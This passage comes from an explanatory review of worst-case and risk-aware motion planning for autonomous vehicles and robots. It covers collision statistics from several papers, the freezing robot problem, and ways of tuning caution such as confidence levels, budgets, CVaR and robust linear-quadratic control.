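| Routes | Robust, list of models | 8.99 | 10.78 | 0.34 |
| Driving styles | Nominal | 1.99 | 9.95 | 2.38 |
| Driving styles | Pessimistic | 7.88 | 10.73 | 0.61 |

On average, both cautious planners scored higher than the nominal planner and within about 1% of the oracle. The worst run scored lower with state intervals (7.88) than with the list of models (8.99), though the two tests involved different unknowns.

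The paper gives no collision counts, but the returns allow a rough estimate. If a crash leaves a return of about 2 and every other run matches the oracle, the nominal planner's mean returns imply that it crashed in about 23% of runs when the routes were unknown and 10% when the driving styles were unknown. Those rates would produce standard deviations of 3.7 and 2.7, not far from the reported ones.

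A planner that picks its model at random is a weak baseline, because a designer could at least fit the model to data, as in the 2020 nominal planners. The 2019 results therefore show how much robust planning helps when the alternative is planning with a bad model.

### When caution raises the average

Pessimism raises the mean return if the crashes it prevents would have lowered the mean by more than the caution does. In the obstacle task, caution lowered the mean return by 1.2, the gap between the oracle's mean and the pessimistic planner's. A crash lowered a run's return by at most about 11.4, the gap between the oracle's mean and the worst nominal run. If the nominal planner otherwise did as well as the oracle, it would have had to crash in at least one run in ten for pessimism to raise the mean return, but it crashed in one in 25.

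At the roundabout, caution lowered the average return by only about 0.1, while a crash lowered a run's return by almost 9, so one or two crashes in 100 runs would have been enough to cancel out the advantage of driving less cautiously.

In these averages, a crash counts only as lost reward, which is a mild penalty for a car. With an extra penalty of 20 per collision, the nominal and pessimistic planners would have had equal averages in the obstacle task. At the intersection, a penalty of 5 would have cancelled the advantage of knowing the routes.

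### How much 100 runs can show

The pessimistic planner had no collisions in 100 runs of each task, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a planner with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash. The safety theorem does not rule this out, because its guarantee is very weak at the listed δ of 0.9 and the simulated cars do not quite follow the linear model.

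Four collisions against none is also weak evidence of a difference. If two equally safe planners had four collisions between them, one planner would have all four about one time in eight. Combining the tasks gives stronger evidence. The nominal planner in the obstacle task and the planner that knew the routes had eight collisions in total, while the pessimistic planner had none. If the planners were equally safe, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The planner that guessed the routes had 33 collisions, so it was almost certainly less safe than the pessimistic planner.

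The difference in mean return in the obstacle task is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The intersection is harder to judge because the reported standard deviations are odd. They are 1.5 for the planner that knew the routes and 0.3 for the one that guessed. The planner that guessed had a mean return of 6.4, and a single run with a return of 3.5 accounts for most of its standard deviation. The other 99 runs would have to have almost the same return, although about a third of them ended in a collision. Leurent and colleagues may have swapped the two figures. If they did, the small advantage of the planner that knew the routes (7.3 against 7.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with the figures as printed it could easily be.

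The obstacle simulation also follows exactly the linear equation that the planner assumes, so it does not test what happens when the model has the wrong form.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that Leurent and colleagues' paper didn't compare their method with others. The published version includes the DQN but no other robust planner. The researchers argued that none applied, because existing methods needed either finitely many states or quadratic costs. They could still have tested a nominal planner that keeps a fixed distance from obstacles. Leurent objected that such margins need too much tuning, but neither paper includes a test of a tuned margin.

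### Racing with interval predictions

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. Its planner samples many random control sequences for a racecar, predicts a state interval for each, rejects any sequence whose interval extends beyond the track, and picks the best of the rest. Unlike the 2020 planner, it treats safety as a strict rule instead of part of the reward, and its intervals cover bounded disturbances instead of an unknown constant.

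The researchers compared the interval-based planner with the same planner without intervals, which checked only the path it would follow if there were no disturbance. Each planner attempted three laps in each of 540 simulated runs, one for each combination of 30 starting states, nine weightings of the cost function and two types of disturbance.

| Planner | Finished | Crashed | Stalled | Mean lap time |
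|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without intervals | 44 | 141 | 355 | 5.97 s |
| With intervals | 504 | 26 | 10 | 5.52 s |

Of the 26 crashes with intervals, 25 began so close to the edge of the track that the planner never found a safe control sequence. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of over 99% in safety violations, excludes runs with such starts. Over all runs, crashes fell by 82%.

The planner without intervals finished 44 of the 60 runs under one of the nine cost weightings and none of the 480 runs under the other eight. Much of the difference between the planners therefore depends on how carefully a designer has to tune each one. This supports Leurent's complaint about tuning, although the planner without intervals stalled in two-thirds of its runs, so it is not a strong baseline.

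Gould and colleagues also compared their interval planner with one that uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a continuous-time form of dynamic programming. This method calculates in advance, on a grid of states, where the car can still avoid a collision. On a car model with three state variables, both planners avoided all collisions, and the interval planner was 6% slower (0.98 m/s against 1.04 m/s), but the grid calculation took over 38 hours. For a model with six state variables, the researchers had to use a coarser grid. The calculation still took more than 115 hours, and the resulting controller crashed before finishing three laps.

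The interval planner drove a real 1/28-scale car for more than 35 consecutive laps without a collision. It compared 1,024 control sequences nearly 60 times a second, planning 0.6 seconds ahead. Cameras measured the car's position very precisely, so the test did not cover the errors of ordinary sensors.

### Margins and strict rules

*DR2-MPPI* (2026) compares a robust planner with a nominal risk-aware planner that has a safety margin, a comparison the 2020 paper lacked. The robust planner guards against the worst probability distribution within a set distance of an estimated one. In a simulated crossing with traffic, the nominal planner had collisions in 52 runs without the margin, while the robust planner completed all 100 of its runs without a collision. The nominal planner did the same when given a margin of 1.88 m, chosen to match the robust planner's effective clearance.

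The robust planner's advantage was its lower average cost, 7.29 against 9.95. The test does not show whether a smaller margin would have been just as safe at a lower average cost.

Strict safety rules, which the 2020 planner lacks, also did better than penalties in *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026). Planners with strict rules had no collisions, while a planner that treated the rules only as preferences had collisions in 3.0% of its runs. A baseline that predicted a single behaviour for the other vehicles had collisions in 15.3%. The best planner, which combined strict rules with preferences, succeeded in 298 of 300 episodes. The paper describes its zero collision rate as observed, not guaranteed, because even 300 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.26%.

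### Highway traffic and hidden cars

The speed a worst-case planner loses depends on the width of its uncertainty set. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests this on recorded highway traffic. The main planner computes two trajectories that share their first 0.4 seconds. One is based on the likely prediction, and the other avoids everywhere nearby cars could reach. The car can therefore drive normally as long as a safe trajectory remains available.

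| Planner | Collisions | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores prediction errors | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s |
| Two trajectories, worst-case reachable sets | 0% | 15.75 m/s |
| Two trajectories, reachable sets learned online | 0% | 19.31 m/s |
| One trajectory, reachable sets learned online | 0% | 14.28 m/s |

The worst-case planner assumed that any driver might accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and it was 21% slower than the planner that ignored prediction errors. A planner that learned each driver's range from observation and planned two trajectories was 3% slower. A planner with the same learned ranges but only one trajectory was the slowest of all. The second trajectory provides some of the benefit of feedback, which a single fixed plan lacks.

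The learned sets are deliberately too small at first and grow when a driver does something outside them, so the planner can fail to allow for the first sudden manoeuvre. The sample may also be tiny, since two baselines' collision rates, 27.27% and 18.18%, equal 3 out of 11 and 2 out of 11. If there were only 11 runs, having no collisions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies a similar idea to tree search. The planner keeps a branch only if the car could still brake safely at the end of it, whatever a hidden vehicle might do. It was tested on a road where a crest reduces the car's view to 15 m. At 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop.

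A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. Adding a safety check after planning prevented the collision, but the controlled car braked hard whether or not anything was there. With the check inside the tree search, it slowed early and smoothly. The experiment simulated only one scenario, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't provide a collision rate.

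### A truck that never goes first

Worst-case planning can also make a vehicle too cautious. In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), a heavy truck and a human driver approach an unregulated crossing at the same speed, and the human may brake or keep going. A robust controller, which must be safe against everything the human might do, never crossed first in 10,000 simulations. A controller that allowed a 5% risk of violating the safety constraint crossed first in 47.57% of simulations and violated the constraint in 1.72%. The paper calls these violations collisions, but the constraint includes a margin of about 0.6 m, so some may have been near misses.

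The controllers in that test planned only once. In a second test, they replanned every 0.3 seconds while the truck had 15 seconds to change lanes in dense traffic. The robust controller succeeded in 69 of 100 runs, compared with 77 and 78 for two of the controllers that accepted some risk. None of them had a collision. The gap of eight or nine runs could be due to chance, and it is far smaller than the gap at the crossing. One likely reason is that replanning lets a cautious controller take advantage of a driver who has already begun to brake.

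## How can a designer choose how cautious the planner is?

Worst-case caution can stop a vehicle altogether. In Leurent's example of overtaking, nobody can be certain that the other car won't change lanes at the last moment, so if the uncertainty set includes that possibility, overtaking always risks a collision. Joining a motorway and crossing an intersection raise the same difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

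### Why robots freeze

A robot can freeze in a crowd partly because its predictions widen with time. If it extrapolates each person's motion separately and allows for random changes of speed, the regions where people might be soon cover the whole room. Narrower predictions help in a sparse crowd, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed must go around them. As more people enter a fixed area, the planner's penalty for even the best remaining path grows without limit. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

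People get through such crowds by making room for each other, so Trautman models the robot and the people jointly, giving a higher probability to combinations of paths that keep everyone apart. He rejects the simpler assumption that people always give way, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. The robot expects cooperation at first, but if a person keeps walking straight ahead, the observations outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around.

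Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. The best version of the joint model performed about as well as a human operator in crowds of about one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version.

A robot can freeze even when the room is not packed. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea of freezing to any overcautious behaviour, such as a self-driving car creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots came to a complete stop only at 0.55.

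Predicting reactions helps a worst-case planner only if the other driver makes room even in the weakest reaction it considers. In the earlier example of cutting in at 16 m/s ahead of a car doing 20 m/s, the planner could count on the other driver slowing to 18.4 m/s within a second. If the range of driving styles had included not braking, the planner couldn't have counted on the other driver slowing at all. Trautman's model avoids this by assigning probabilities to reactions, but it then gives no worst-case guarantee.

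Some people don't cooperate with a robot because they haven't noticed it or don't care. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) plan for such people in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* by having the robot account for whether a person is aware of the danger. They also find that a robot becomes much less efficient if it ignores that people predict its movements. Their planner's safety guarantee is probabilistic.

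*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses predicted paths or limits on how other agents can move, without assuming that they help to avoid collisions. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists several remedies for freezing in robots that learn to navigate by trial and error. One of them, a 2025 method, predicts congestion to help the robot through cluttered areas.

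### The confidence level

A designer can adjust the 2020 planner's caution most directly by changing δ, the accepted probability that the uncertainty set misses the true θ. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the term √(2 ln(1/δ)) from about 2.1 to 3.7. The width β of the confidence ellipsoid grows by a smaller proportion because it also depends on the amount of data and the known limit on θ. In the earlier friction example with 100 observations, this change reduces the accepted risk by a factor of 100 and widens the range for θ by about a fifth, from ±0.057 to ±0.068.

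A strict confidence level therefore has little downside in most situations. It can still change the planner's choice in a close case, because the pessimistic reward drops to 0 as soon as the state interval touches an obstacle. But relaxing δ will rarely get an overly cautious planner to move, since δ affects only the range of θ. The worst case still covers every disturbance within its bounds and every route on the planner's list, however unlikely.

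Changing δ changes only the size of the uncertainty set. For the new δ, the pessimistic value is still a lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ, and dynamic programming over intervals works as before.

### The list of models

Removing models from the list has a much larger effect. If the list no longer includes a model in which the other car swerves, overtaking can go from having a worst-case value near 0 to being the best plan. The guarantee then holds only if the other driver behaves in one of the ways still on the list.

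Leurent reviews several safety standards that help a designer decide which behaviours the planner can ignore. Passive motion safety requires only that the robot be stationary whenever a collision could occur, so it doesn't have to prevent others from hitting it. The stronger passive-friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. Leurent notes that this is the same as guarding against every behaviour except those in which others fail to brake or avoid a collision when they could. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety draws more on traffic law, with five main rules based on the legal duty of care.

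Shortening the list of models makes the planner less cautious. It also saves computation, because dynamic programming has to track a predicted state or interval and a total reward for each model.

A designer can also tune pessimism purely to improve performance. Osogami and Takahashi did this in *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (2019) for Pommerman, a game in which bombs explode ten steps after a player places them. A program has a tenth of a second to choose each move, and the players' moves can combine in up to 1,296 ways per step, so a full search cannot look ten steps ahead in time. Their programs search one step ahead and then follow a single invented future, in which each opponent simultaneously occupies many of the squares it could have reached.

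One of the programs stops the opponents from spreading after a set number of steps, and Osogami and Takahashi chose that number by having programs play each other. Their two entries came first and third in a 2018 competition. But the invented future can be harsher or milder than the real worst case, so the score computed from it is not a lower bound.

### The best average above a guaranteed minimum

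Accepting a slightly lower guarantee can raise the average return a lot. In the version of the cart example with a penalty of 0.01 on the first wheel move, starting with the wheel instead of the gears lowers the guarantee from 0.8 to 0.79 but raises the average from 0.80 to 0.94. A designer who asked for the best average among policies that always return more than 0.78 would get the policy that starts with the wheel.

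Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, solve problems of this kind by dynamic programming. They assume finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and an undiscounted return. The state must also include w, the reward collected so far. Let Z(k, s, w) be the best average final return with k moves left, and let L be the level that the return must always exceed. Then

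Z(k, s, w) = maxₐ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) Z(k − 1, s′, w + r)

where r is the reward for moving from s to s′ under action a. At the end, Z(0, s, w) is w if w is above L, and minus infinity otherwise. One forbidden outcome with any positive probability makes the whole average minus infinity, so the planner avoids every action that could lead to one.

The constraint also saves computation. The planner first computes the highest return it could guarantee from each state. If that return plus w doesn't exceed L, no continuation can satisfy the constraint, so the planner can skip that branch.

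Ermon and colleagues tested the method on a Californian road network with 18,263 junctions and random travel times. The constraint shortened the longest possible journey for one trip without raising the average, but it made the average journey longer for another. The method also allows other goals, such as maximising the chance of reaching an airport three hours before a flight while never arriving after check-in closes.

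The guarantee covers every outcome the model allows, however unlikely. An error in a probability therefore affects only the average, unless the designer has given a possible event zero probability. The constraint doesn't prevent freezing, though. If another driver might swerve at any moment and L rules out a collision, standing still may be the only way to satisfy it. If standing still fails too, every policy scores minus infinity, so a policy that fails once in a million runs gets the same score as one that fails every time.

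### A budget for expected risk

A softer approach is to limit risk on average. The planner maximises the expected return while keeping the expected total of a separate measure of harm, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward would offset a given amount of harm, but normally has to fix the budget before training. In a budgeted Markov decision process, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016, a single policy takes the budget as an input, so the designer can change it while the system runs. Leurent's thesis extends the method from finite to continuous states and from known to unknown dynamics.

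Dynamic programming again works on a larger state, which now includes the remaining budget. At each step the policy chooses both an action and the budget to carry forward, and it may have to choose at random. Suppose a risky action has a return of 10 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a return and cost of 0, and the budget is 0.5. On average, choosing each action half the time returns 5 and uses the whole budget. The only deterministic choice within the budget is the safe action, which returns 0.

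This recursion may not converge. Each repetition of the ordinary recursion shrinks the errors in its estimates, but Leurent proves that the budgeted version can increase the difference between two estimates. He also proves that it shrinks the difference when expected return changes slowly enough with expected cost in both estimates. He therefore thinks it is likely to converge when the true values are this smooth, and it did converge in his experiments, but he cannot guarantee it.

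In the driving test, a car on a two-way road could overtake slow traffic in the oncoming lane, and the budget limited the share of time it spent there. With a budget of 1, the car moved into the oncoming lane at once and drove as fast as it could. With a budget of 0, it stayed in its own lane at low speed. With a budget of 0.2, it sometimes overtook and quickly moved back to its own lane.

One trained model covered this range almost as well as a baseline that needed ten training runs. But with a budget of 0, the car's measured cost was still about 0.1, probably because the neural network underestimated the cost. The budget therefore changed how the car drove but did not strictly limit its cost.

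Even an exact solution would control only the average. A car could meet a budget of 0.1 by spending a tenth of every trip in the oncoming lane, or by spending one whole trip in ten there. Ermon and colleagues object to limits on averages because such limits rule out very few individual outcomes.

### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. In the earlier roundabout example, merging gives a reward of 1 with probability 99% and −99 with probability 1%. The worst 5% of outcomes are the 1% that end in an accident and another 4% that go well, so the CVaR at α = 5% is (1 × −99 + 4 × 1)/5 = −19.

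Changing α can change the decision. The CVaR of merging is −3 at α = 25% and −9 at α = 10%. If waiting had a reward of −4 instead of 0, the planner would merge at α = 25% and wait at α = 10%.

The planner can't compute CVaR by applying it separately to each step, because the worst few per cent of whole trajectories need not be the worst at every step. It can instead use the identity

CVaR = max over y of [ y − (average of max(y − w, 0)) / α ]

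where w is now the total return. For any fixed y, the expression in brackets is the average of a score that depends only on the total return and never falls as that return rises. The recursion of Ermon and colleagues covers scores of this kind, so the planner can use dynamic programming with the reward so far added to the state. It then repeats the calculation for different values of y and keeps the best result.

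CVaR doesn't bound the return of any single run. If accidents are much rarer than α, most of the worst outcomes are ordinary bad luck, which dilutes the effect of accidents on the average. CVaR also requires probabilities, but it protects against limited errors in them. It is equivalently defined as the lowest average return that an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 5%, the adversary could raise the chance of an accident from 1% to 20%, which again gives −19.

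### What caution costs in linear-quadratic control

For linear systems with quadratic costs, researchers can calculate how much performance a controller loses by being cautious. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies such a system with two disturbances, one random and one chosen by an adversary at each step. In one version of the problem, the adversary is penalized by c² times the square of the disturbance it adds. When c is large, the adversary has little effect. Lowering c strengthens the adversary, which makes the controller more cautious. Below a certain c, no controller can keep the cost finite.

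Dynamic programming works here on the ordinary state. The adversary makes a new choice at each step and the penalties it incurs add up, so the planner can solve the problem backwards. The value remains a quadratic function of the state at every step.

Lee and colleagues compare the cautious controller with the nominal one when the adversary is absent. For a given system, their upper and lower bounds on the cautious controller's extra cost both shrink like 1/c⁴ as c grows. To see why, suppose a position x changes at each step by the control u plus a disturbance, and each step costs x² + u². The table gives the long-run cost per step for three controllers, first under random disturbances with variance 1 and then under a steady push of size 1, the worst disturbance of that average power.

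| Controller | Share of the error corrected each step | Cost, random disturbances | Cost, steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 62% | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| Cautious, c = 4 | 65% | 1.621 | 3.39 |
| Cautious, c = 2 | 76% | 1.673 | 2.74 |

At c = 4, the controller reduces the cost of the steady push by 6% and raises the ordinary cost by less than 0.2%. At c = 2, the reduction is 24% and the increase is 3.4%. The first increase in caution barely raises the ordinary cost because the nominal controller minimizes that cost, and the cost curve is flat at its minimum. Caution moves the controller away from the minimum by a distance roughly proportional to 1/c², and the extra cost grows with the square of that distance.

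Caution sacrifices more performance in systems that are hard to control. Lee and colleagues varied how strongly a system's speed affects its position when the controls act only on the speed. As that effect weakened, the performance gap between the cautious and nominal controllers grew. In a simulation of a Boeing 747, the cautious controller did almost as well as the nominal one under ordinary random disturbances, and better when the average disturbance drifted slowly.

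The resulting guarantee limits the expected cost, but not the cost of every run, when disturbances have limited average power. The favourable trade-off also does not carry over directly to driving. When the reward drops to 0 in a collision, a slightly wider margin may not reduce the reward at all, or it may rule out the only gap in traffic.

### When is a hard worst case worth the price?

A planner that maximises average reward needs a collision penalty whose size depends on how rare collisions should be. Leurent, citing Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, notes that if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, a planner will avoid an accident with probability p only if the penalty is around 1/p, or about a million for a one-in-a-million accident. Such large, rare penalties make learning difficult, and the planner will still accept an occasional collision in exchange for enough speed.

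The probabilities are also hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one. A hard worst case requires neither a penalty for failure nor a probability, which is a strong argument for using it when failure is intolerable and the designer can list its possible causes.

Because a worst-case planner ignores probability, it also gives up useful actions. It refuses to overtake whether the other driver swerves once in ten times or once in a billion. Leurent notes that many ordinary moments on a highway would end in a collision if another driver behaved badly enough, and he calls a strategy of avoiding them all "overly cautious and unacceptable".

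How cautious the planner should be depends largely on what the system can do when it is unsure. A warehouse robot that stops usually loses only time, so its designer can include a long list of possible failures with little downside. A car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. If its planner treats stopping as safe because the drivers behind might brake, the planner already relies on their cooperation.
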